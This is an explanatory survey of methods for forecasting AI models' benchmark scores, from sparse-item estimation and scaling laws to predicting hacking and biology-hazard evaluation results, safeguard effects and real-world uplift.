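Careful selection of items may matter less than it seems. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for estimating a new model's full benchmark score from up to 50 of its answers and the full results of a reference set of models. The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each.

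In one test, the reference set was a random three-quarters of the models. In another, it was the weakest half, and the new models were the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error in points for five of the methods:

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
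| Best of 10,000 random sets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT, from tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, a regression on randomly chosen items beat almost all the other methods, and searching through 10,000 sets of items for the best one barely improved it. With 50 items, the regression was more accurate than simply averaging the scores on 100 items, which had an error of 3.3.

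For stronger models, the same regression was about three times worse than the plain average. This is partly because the regression can't learn from items that every reference model failed, so it gives them no weight. A stronger model may pass many such items without raising its estimate. Running 200 items hardly helped, because the relation learned from the weaker models was still wrong. GP-IRT did much better than the regression but no longer beat the plain average.

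Zhang and colleagues found that nearly every method except the plain average tended to have larger errors for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was unlike those of the reference models. A new model with unusual strengths could therefore get a poor estimate even if its overall score is ordinary.

### Correcting a small real sample

The corrected average in the table keeps the real answers as its main evidence and uses predictions only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. In a slightly simplified form, the estimate is

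estimate = Ȳ(run) − (Ŷ(run) − Ŷ(all)),

where Ȳ(run) is the model's actual average on the items it answered, Ŷ(run) is the average prediction for those items and Ŷ(all) is the average prediction for the whole benchmark.

Suppose a model answers 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000 and passes 60%. Its predicted pass rate averages 66% on those 50 items but 62% on all 1,000. The sample was apparently 4 points too easy, so the estimate is 60 − 4 = 56%. If every prediction were 20 points higher, the averages would be 86% and 82%, and the estimate would still be 56%. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise, but they don't make it consistently too high or too low.

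In *CollabEval*, Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) combine this correction with matrix completion. Their matrix has a row for each model and a column for each item, with full or nearly full rows for older models and sparse rows for new ones. They fill the gaps with a low-rank method, then apply the correction. To measure the prediction errors fairly, they split the items that the new models answered into groups and predict the new models' answers to each group without using those answers. They also give the predictions less weight when these are uninformative.

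They tested CollabEval on five datasets, including MMLU, translation into 55 languages and SWE-bench, the set of software problems that SWE-bench Verified was drawn from. Its 90% confidence intervals contained the true average close to 90% of the time. On average, it needed about 45% of the items to be as precise as a plain average of 60% of them. It still improved on the plain average when the older models were the weakest available, but by less than when they were chosen at random. It compared two new models best when both answered the same items.

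The guarantee depends on choosing the items at random, and holds only approximately in small samples. PaperBench has just twenty papers to reproduce, so running nine of them wouldn't be enough to rely on the guarantee. The method also can't estimate a score on a benchmark that the new model hasn't started, because there would be no real answers to correct the prediction with. For a costly hacking test with hundreds of tasks, though, correcting the prediction with a random sample seems much safer than using the prediction alone.

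### Describing what an item requires

None of these methods work on a benchmark that no model has taken, because they estimate an item's difficulty from models' answers to it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, estimate difficulty from the item's content instead. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves.

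Predicting where someone with a false belief will look for a lost object might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The rubric for amount of work separates a task's length from the difficulty of its reasoning. A model with a 95% chance of getting each of ten simple sums right has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten right.

A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. The researchers then tested 15 models on the items. For each model and rubric, they plotted the success rate against the level of demand and summarised the curve as an ability level. This gives each model a profile of 18 abilities, which, unlike IRT abilities, don't depend on which other models were in the study.

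In Zhou and colleagues' simplest illustration, a model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) is given an item with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that it will fail, because its second ability is 2 and the item requires 4. Its surplus in the third ability doesn't make up for this, though it could in the multidimensional formula above. For actual predictions, they trained a statistical model to estimate the chance of success from an item's demand levels and from how easy its answer is to guess.

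A language model can rate the demands of a new benchmark's items before anyone runs them, and averaging the chances of success predicted from those ratings gives an estimated score. When the researchers held out entire tasks or benchmarks, this approach predicted individual results better than methods that used the text of the items directly. People can also inspect the ratings to see which demand led to a low prediction, which they can't do when a language model guesses a score from a benchmark's description.

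A hacking test could still depend on a skill that none of the rubrics describes, such as recovering from a failed attack during a long operation. The 18 rubrics also measure what an item requires of a model that is trying to succeed, so they can't predict whether a model would refuse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for behaviour that affects safety.

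## Predicting models stronger than those already tested

A forecaster has to extrapolate to predict results for a model stronger than all those already tested, assuming that a relation seen among weaker models continues in the same shape. Methods that work well among similar models can fail here, as Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found with regression.

### Two curves that agree on weak models

Suppose scores on a hacking test follow the S-shaped curve used earlier, σ(α(C − D)), with capability C, slope α and midpoint D (the benchmark's difficulty). Here are two such curves:

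| Capability | Slope 1, midpoint 3 | Slope 1.5, midpoint 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 50% | 73% |

If the only models tested have capabilities of 0 and 1, their scores provide little evidence about which curve is right. The curves agree at 1 and differ by 1.8 points at 0, where the standard error on a 100-item test is about 2 points. But for a new model with a capability of 3, one curve predicts 50% and the other 73%. If the developer's threshold for adding safeguards were 60%, the choice of curve would determine whether it added them.

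Testing the weakest model on more items helps slowly, since it would take nearly 500 items to make the 1.8-point difference between the curves twice the standard error. Testing one model with a capability of 2 would help much more, because the curves are 11 points apart there. Forecasts are therefore much safer once at least one tested model is strong enough for its score to have started rising. If every model so far scores zero, the data fit any curve that starts to rise at a high enough capability.

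The forecaster may also misjudge the new model's capability. On the steeper curve, underestimating capability by 0.5 causes an error of 18 points for a model expected to score 50%, but less than 3 points for one expected to score 95%. Forecasts are least reliable in the middle of the curve, where scores rise fastest, and decisions often depend on scores in that range.

### The observational scaling law

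Traditional scaling laws predict scores from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Within one family (models that a developer trained in much the same way at different sizes), the relation is often close to

logit(score) ≈ β log(compute) + α.

But a family rarely has more than five models, and its β and α don't apply to other families. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, scored 43.9% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 2 7B scored 43.8% with 72 times as much training compute (not counting the compute Microsoft used to generate the text).

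Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with a measure of capability that all families share. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect scores on standard benchmarks. They used eight, including MMLU, the maths problems of GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, for 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families.
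2. Run a principal component analysis and keep three components. Each model m then has three numbers, S(m). The largest component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and all three for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted them as general, reasoning and programming capability.
3. Relate these numbers to compute within each family f, using S(m) ≈ θ(f) log C(m) + ν(f), where C(m) is the model's training compute. The values of θ and ν describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capability.
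4. Run the target task on weaker models and fit score = σ(β·S(m) + α), with the same β and α for every family.
5. Calculate S for a stronger model from its standard benchmark scores, and read its predicted score off the curve.

A forecaster can skip the third step if the stronger model already has standard benchmark scores, and so can use the method for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret. In that case, the forecaster is mainly predicting the model's score on a difficult test from its scores on easier ones. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet requires the third step, which needs a model family with enough smaller members to extrapolate from.

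To make the curves easier to read, Ruan and colleagues express capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. For subtracting three-digit numbers, their fitted curve is

logit(score) = 5.50 log₁₀(C) − 8.92,

with C in units of 10²¹ operations. A model equivalent to C = 21 should score 16%, and a model equivalent to C = 84 should score 84%. Someone who had tested only one model on each side of this range would see a sudden jump, although the curve is smooth.

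### Tests on stronger models

Because of such jumps, some researchers had called certain abilities "emergent", meaning that they seemed to appear abruptly at some scale and to be unpredictable from smaller models. Ruan and colleagues tested four of these abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict the performance of stronger ones. The usual cut-off was the training compute of Llama 2 7B, 8.4 × 10²² operations, which put 47 models in the weaker group and 30 in the stronger one.

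At that cut-off, many of the weaker models were almost perfect at arithmetic, which would have made the prediction trivial, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the cut-off for the arithmetic tasks to a quarter of its usual value. They also left GSM8K out of the standard benchmarks because it tests similar skills. On all four tasks, predictions from the components had a lower mean squared error than predictions from training compute. When they varied the cut-off, three components did better overall than compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons.

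The method was less successful at predicting scores on transcription into the phonetic alphabet. It correctly predicted that scores would rise, but not the shape of the rise. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the standard benchmarks may not cover the skill involved. For the Persian questions, few of the weaker models scored above chance, so the confidence intervals were wider, as expected from the two-curve example.

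Ruan and colleagues ran smaller tests on agents, using overall results from AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many steps. They held out the top 10% of models on each, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, even though the held-out models led the others by more than 10 points. HumanEval, a programming test, had the largest weight on both benchmarks, so programming skill seemed particularly informative about agent performance. But these results are weak evidence because they cover only a few top models on two benchmarks. When Ruan and colleagues held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the curve somewhat underestimated the strongest ones.

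They also predicted how much two prompting methods would help on GSM8K. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the model sees worked examples and writes out its reasoning before answering. *Self-consistency* samples several such answers, five in this case, and combines them. The curves fitted to weaker models give these scores:

| Equivalent model | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | With self-consistency |
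|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama 2 70B | 17% | 61% | 66% |

The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting grows from about 10 points to 44. This matters for safety forecasts because testing a weak model with plain prompts would show little of what a strong model could later do with better prompting. The stronger models' results closely matched the predicted curves.

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. This is a stricter test than holding out existing models, since nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the results. The formulas predicted performance on the "emergent" tasks well. Their predictions for GSM8K with a plain prompt were somewhat off but still better than predictions based on compute.

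Ruan and colleagues also tried harder benchmarks, such as GPQA, but had to raise the cut-off to include enough models that did better than chance. They left out benchmarks on which the existing models barely succeeded, so their test doesn't show how well stronger models' scores on such benchmarks can be predicted.

Fitting a curve still requires running the target task on several weaker models. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave almost the same curves as all 47. They chose whole families to minimise

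tr(SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹),

where S holds the components of all the models, S_M holds those of the chosen ones and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The quantity is proportional to the expected prediction error across the full set, and it is small when the chosen models vary along every component. Randomly chosen models gave much worse predictions, even when there were 16 of them. For an expensive test, it is therefore better to run a few very different models than many similar ones.

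### What later work changed

These results date from 2024, and the strongest models tested are now far behind today's best models. The results also predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Ruan and colleagues mostly used simple prompts and acknowledged that their tests did not cover further training or heavy computation at answer time. They also did not account for contamination.

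*Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) predicts the results of a stronger model that has no scores at all. It estimates a few latent skills from the model's number of parameters and amount of training data, then predicts the results from those skills. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn size and data into skills. All families and benchmarks share the same skills, so data from other families help to estimate the scaling curve for a family with few models. The estimated skills can also be used to predict results on more complex tasks and the effect of extra computation at answer time.

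Extrapolating from smaller models in the same family suits a developer planning its next model, since it already has the smaller models and knows the next one's intended size. Outsiders usually lack this information for leading models. A change in training methods could also alter the family's efficiency, which could not be detected from the smaller models.

Kearns criticised observational scaling laws for a different reason. They rely on principal components, so the curve may fit noise as well as ability. One of the formulas Ruan and colleagues published seems to have this problem. The curve for three-digit subtraction, when written in terms of the original benchmarks, gives the most weight to XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what pronouns refer to. Ten more points on XWinograd would raise a model's predicted subtraction score from 15% to 84%. That weight probably reflects which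 models were in the sample more than any real connection between pronouns and arithmetic.

In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, a language model's size influences a few capabilities, and these capabilities and measurement error together produce its scores. This approach predicted held-out benchmarks more accurately than the observational scaling law did. That is evidence that it transfers better to new tasks, but predicting stronger models is a different problem. A forecaster who wants to know how the next model will do on a new hacking test faces both problems.

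### Forecasting agents from the calendar

An outsider forecasting how next year's best model will perform has neither its benchmark scores nor its size. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used the release date instead. Their preferred method first fits a straight line from date to general capability, using only models that were the best available when they came out. It then fits a sigmoid from capability to the target benchmark score, using all models, since weaker models should follow the same curve.

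They tried two measures of capability: the largest principal component of the other benchmarks (PC-1), and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings have no ceiling, but their meaning depends on which other models are in the pool. The Epoch Capabilities Index could be used the same way today.

Pimpale and colleagues tested six versions of the method on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each later group from the earlier ones. The table gives the RMSE in points for models at the frontier:

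| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predictions that started from the date were more accurate when they first estimated a measure of capability and then used it to predict benchmark scores. A separate test predicted the scores directly from each measure, and PC-1 had an error of 6.8 points, compared with 10.2 for compute. This result supports Ruan and colleagues' central idea using different data. However, there were few frontier models to predict, and some test periods were only two months long. An error of 8 or 9 points over such a short period doesn't show how large the error would be after a year.

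Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on Elo ratings because these were available for almost all leading models. They made "low-elicitation" forecasts for their own simple agent and "high-elicitation" forecasts that included the best public results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent using that model solved 62%.

| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Forecast date of strong performance | 95% interval |
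|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

"Strong performance" means a score of 90% by the best agents on the first two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, it means a score of 1, the level of human experts.

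The SWE-bench Verified forecast was fairly close. In November 2025, two months before the forecast date, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 6 points below the forecast for the best agents. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low because most of their data predated reasoning models. The simple-agent forecast is harder to judge against that score because it assumed a basic agent limited to 50 messages and two million tokens (word fragments) per task.

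According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Training on the problems would raise scores, while faulty tests would lower them. Pimpale and colleagues let the sigmoid rise to 100%, but if the tests for a tenth of the tasks rejected every correct solution, the curve should level off at 90%. An early forecast is unlikely to detect this limit because weaker models still score far below it.

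For Cybench, the closest of the three to a dangerous-capability test, the forecasts for simple and advanced agents were only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues attribute this small gap to how little effort anyone had put into getting good results on it. The high-elicitation forecast therefore assumes that this effort will continue roughly as before. If many more people start building agents for hacking, scores could rise faster than forecast, even with the same models. The RE-Bench interval covers almost eight years, so nearly any outcome would be consistent with it.

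### BenchPress on newly released models

Matrix completion can also predict a new model's scores if someone has already run a few benchmarks on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this with 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each, they fitted BenchPress only to the 23 to 59 models released earlier, then revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores at random and predicted the others. They chose the period before looking at any prediction errors, which makes it less likely that they picked a favourable one.

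The median error across the 27 models was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures are too flattering, especially the last, because revealed scores counted as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores. With ten revealed, ten of its 21 errors were zero by definition, so the median was simply the smallest of the 11 real errors. Even for a model with 34 scores, the middle value among the 27, the reported median would be only about the seventh or eighth smallest of 24 real errors. Models with more scores give a more realistic picture:

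| Model | Known scores | Error, 1 revealed | Error, 5 revealed | Error, 10 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Median of all 27 | 34 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

An error of 4 to 6 points after ten revealed scores is still useful, and close to the 4.6 points BenchPress achieved when its training data included newer models. A few real results help a lot in predicting a new model's other scores. But the test left out scores that BenchPress could not predict from the older models, so it doesn't cover benchmarks introduced along with a new model.

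Newer models are also not necessarily stronger. The 27 targets included small models such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, which were weaker than some models already in the matrix, so BenchPress could interpolate their scores. The results therefore combine easy and hard cases, and the median is weak evidence of how well BenchPress predicts the few models that were stronger than all earlier ones.

In another experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided all 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted the newest third's other scores after revealing three per model. Predictions were more accurate when BenchPress had learned from the middle third than from the oldest. In the two-curve example, the middle third would contain the model with a capability of 2. Continuing to test the current generation is therefore useful for forecasting the next one, even if the current results seem unsurprising.

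### Choosing between the two methods

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran the observational scaling law on their own matrix. It needs a complete set of standard benchmark scores for every model, which the matrix doesn't have, so they tried two ways of supplying one:

| Method | MedAE |
|---|---|
| Scaling law, with the eight best-covered benchmarks and their gaps filled | 5.94 |
| Scaling law, with the whole matrix filled first | 12.17 |
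| BenchPress | 4.63 |

The scaling law was at a disadvantage here. Ruan and colleagues used data in which each benchmark was missing less than 5% of its scores, but this matrix is missing 76.7%. Some target benchmarks had scores from as few as two models, fewer than are needed to fit the curve. The eight-benchmark version also did not use a model's other scores, whereas BenchPress used them all.

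This comparison hid scores at random, so most targets had models of similar strength elsewhere in the matrix. Zeng and Papailiopoulos still recommend the scaling law for a much stronger model with no comparable model in the data, because Ruan and colleagues designed it to extrapolate from weak models to strong ones. The recommendation is sensible, but the comparison didn't test it. The scaling law doesn't remove the ambiguity between the two curves either. BenchPress works in logits, so its predictions also follow a sigmoid as a model's latent factors increase, and with both methods the slope has to be estimated from whatever weaker models are available.

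## Predicting dangerous-capability results

The accuracy figures so far come almost entirely from benchmarks of maths, coding, science and general knowledge, so a developer can't use them to judge how far off a predicted hacking or bioweapons score might be. No one appears to have published a study that hides a column of dangerous-capability scores, predicts it from general benchmarks and reports the error for that column. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some CyberGym scores along with scores from other benchmarks, but their median error of 4.6 points covers all 133 benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues forecast future scores on Cybench and RE-Bench, but they checked their method on general benchmarks. The direct evidence consists of a few small comparisons between general and dangerous-capability scores for the same models.

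### Hacking scores beside general ones

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results for seven models on both kinds of benchmark. Their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, ranged only from 85.5% to 90.2%. On CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit known flaws in web applications, they ranged from 26.7% to 66.7%. CAISI's figures give these correlations:

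| | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.57 | 0.27 |

The correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only seven models. The 95% interval is 0.37 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.88, and −0.31 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.58.

As a rough hold-out test on the same figures, we can predict each model's CVE-Bench score from a straight line fitted to the other six models. If the line uses SWE-bench Verified scores, the median error is 7.7 points and the largest is 16.4. If it uses GPQA scores, the median error is 14.9 points, which is worse than the 12.1 points from guessing the average of the other six. In this sample, coding scores helped to predict hacking scores and science scores did not. This is plausible because fixing a bug and exploiting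 one both require an agent to read and run code.

### Science knowledge and time horizons

Tests of knowledge give a more encouraging result. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Of these, 304 concerned specific hazards and the rest covered ordinary science. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the 304 hazard questions as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

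Ordinary science scores therefore seem to predict hazardous knowledge well, at least among models as different as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.5. The order of the top models was less stable. GPT-5.5 led on the full set, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro led on the hazardous questions by 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. Most of the hazardous questions (265 of the 304) were about chemistry, so the result is weaker evidence about biology. The result may also hold for WMDP, a well-known multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but Jin and colleagues did not include WMDP scores in this comparison.

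For autonomy, the closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of general capability with METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the two were closely related in a small sample. Epoch AI estimates that when it launched its capability index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a three-point error would make the predicted horizon too long or too short by a factor of about 1.5.

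According to Aigazine, Epoch AI used the index to predict horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The index accounted for 92% of the variation in METR's results. That percentage probably makes the index look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI's list of METR results runs from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5, and such a wide range of models inflates correlations.

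For AI research, and for practical work in biology and chemistry, there seems to be no comparable evidence at all.

### Models ahead of the trend and behind it

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

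These results differ greatly from what release dates would predict, but Mythos Preview may also have been ahead in general ability. If so, someone who knew its general scores would have been less surprised by its hacking scores. The hacking index doesn't test whether hacking scores can be predicted either, because Epoch AI calculates it from those scores.

Open-weight models may be further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best of them were, on average, four months behind closed models on its general index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute estimates it at four to seven months, according to The Decoder, so the two gaps could be the same size. If the hacking gap is larger, a forecaster who relied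 on general scores would slightly overestimate how well open-weight models can hack.

### Single skills and whole attacks

Hacking tests don't all rank models in the same order. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but behind both on ExploitBench. CyberGym gives the model a description of a flaw and requires it to crash the program. ExploitBench requires the model to use a flaw in a browser engine to gain increasing control over the browser, up to running its own code. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so small differences in scores may mean little. A method that predicted CyberGym scores perfectly might still predict poorly which models can write a working exploit.

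A complete attack is even harder because it requires many steps in a row. Suppose an attack has 20 independent steps and any failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 95% of individual steps will complete the attack 36% of the time, and a model that succeeds at 99% will complete it 82% of the time. A test of individual skills could easily fail to distinguish them. The suite in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, has 40 single-skill challenges, and a score of 95% on 40 tasks has a standard error of 3.4 points. Real agents can often recover from a failed step, so their completion rate depends less steeply on their success rate at each step, but recovery is another skill that the short tasks may not measure.

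Results on long attacks do differ sharply between models. On CyScenarioBench, where only complete runs count, Epoch AI lists these scores:

| Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the most abrupt change. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both GPT-6 models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A forecaster could not have told from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures how soon a later model would succeed.

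### Attempts, budgets and versions

According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), hacking benchmarks are not directly comparable because they differ in their tasks, the software around the model and what counts as success. Its comparison covers published benchmarks, but developers' own tests differ just as much. OpenAI reports whether a model solves a simulated network in any of 16 attempts, while most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's hacking index count single attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 10% with one attempt and 81% with 16.

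Results also depend on the token budget. In a Lyptus Research study described by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so this increase of nearly 1.8 doublings equals about ten months of progress. An accurate prediction of the two-million-token result could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do.

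Versions of a model that share a name can differ in capability, so they should have separate rows in a score matrix. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026 was much better. People reached opposite conclusions about whether Mythos was a leap, depending on which version they compared.

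### What a model knows, withholds and produces

Jin and colleagues argue that a model's danger has three parts that evaluators should score separately. *Knowledge* is the model's IRT ability on the multiple-choice questions. *Defence* is how well the model resists an automated attacker that seeks dangerous help over five rounds of conversation, scored from 0 to 100 and measured in 298 scenarios. *Harm*, also scored out of 100, combines how often the model withholds an answer to 200 open-ended questions with how usable its answers are when it does respond.

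| Model | Knowledge (logits) | Defence | Answers withheld | Severity of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −3.07 | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 60.2 | 1% | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.14 | 89.9 | 14% | 73.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.37 | 99.6 | 18% | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.40 | 96.3 | 12% | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 have almost the same amount of knowledge, but their defence scores are 30 points apart. Claude Opus 4.8 withholds the most answers of these five models and gives the most severe answers when it does respond. Nobody could infer either fact from a science benchmark.

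Across all 12 models, the rank correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and defence, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between defence and severity. None was statistically significant after Jin and colleagues corrected for testing several pairs. The 95% interval for the largest correlation ran from 0.02 to 0.88, so the relationships could be negligible or strong. The study is better evidence that the three measures can diverge in particular models than of how closely they are related in general.

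Jin and colleagues also calculate an *expected harm* by multiplying severity by the share of questions answered. For Claude Opus 4.8 this is 0.82 × 78.0 = 63.9, lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 69.6. But Claude Opus 4.8 left 18% of questions unanswered, and 17 of those 18 percentage points were empty replies, which the researchers attribute to a filter outside the model. If only written refusals count as unanswered, its expected harm rises to 0.99 × 78.0 = 77.2, higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

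The severity scores are rough. They came from GPT-4o-mini, which graded a sample of 50 answers an average of 18.4 points higher than three human experts did. It ranked the answers in a fairly similar order, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

A smaller trial in cybersecurity showed the same pattern. Three older models all scored at least 98.7% on multiple-choice questions, but their defence scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2. The questions were too easy to separate the models, so the results could not have predicted the differences in defence scores.

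A forecaster has to decide whether to predict results with or without safeguards, and often can't find enough data on either. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that companies rarely tested both versions of a model, while outside evaluators mostly tested the version with safeguards. Labels saying whether a model had safeguards were also unreliable. In one set of hacking tests, models that Meta described as having no guardrails still refused some requests. A forecaster who fitted a curve to such data would mistake those refusals for a lack of skill.

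### Hacking material removed from training

Refusals hide an ability the model still has. A developer can also try to prevent the model from acquiring that ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing its weights. This lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

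A forecaster who correctly predicted 90.5% for a model with ordinary training would have been 9.5 points too high after the removal, and might not have been able to tell from the model's maths or science scores. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. However, it reversed only about a sixth of the rise since Kimi K3, so a forecaster who assumed that removing the material had removed the ability would have been much further off.

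The rise is the harder part to predict. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the two models share a base and differ mainly in post-training, the training developers add after a model has learned to predict text. A forecast based on size would have put the new model close to 33%. Similarly, Z.ai attributes every improvement in GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2 to post-training and calls the model's hacking ability emergent, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). General scores measured after post-training might have given some warning in both cases, but there is no published forecast to check.

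Beam's developer also excluded exploits and malware from the training data and trained the model to refuse hacking requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the model's hacking ability as limited. Unlike Moonshot's figures, this description doesn't show how much the exclusion reduced that ability, because there is no score for a version of Beam trained on the excluded material. With open weights, any reduction may also be temporary, since others can train the model further on that material.

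### From a benchmark to real-world uplift

Most of these tests measure what a model can do on its own or what it writes. Policymakers usually care about *uplift*, which is how much more people can achieve with the model than with other resources. Predicting uplift from general scores takes two inferences, and each one loses information. If general scores correlated at 0.8 with a biology benchmark, and that benchmark correlated at 0.5 with uplift, general scores would correlate with uplift at only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, assuming the two were connected only through the benchmark.

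Hong and colleagues (February 2026) measured uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A model's good scores on written biology questions evidently don't guarantee that a beginner using it will succeed at lab work, which also takes manual skill and practice.

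The trial could have missed a real benefit from the help. With two equal groups and a 10% success rate in each, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be nearly 10 percentage points, so even a near-doubling of the success rate might not have been statistically significant. The result also may not apply to today's models, which are much stronger than those of mid-2025, or to people with laboratory experience, who might benefit in ways that novices can't.

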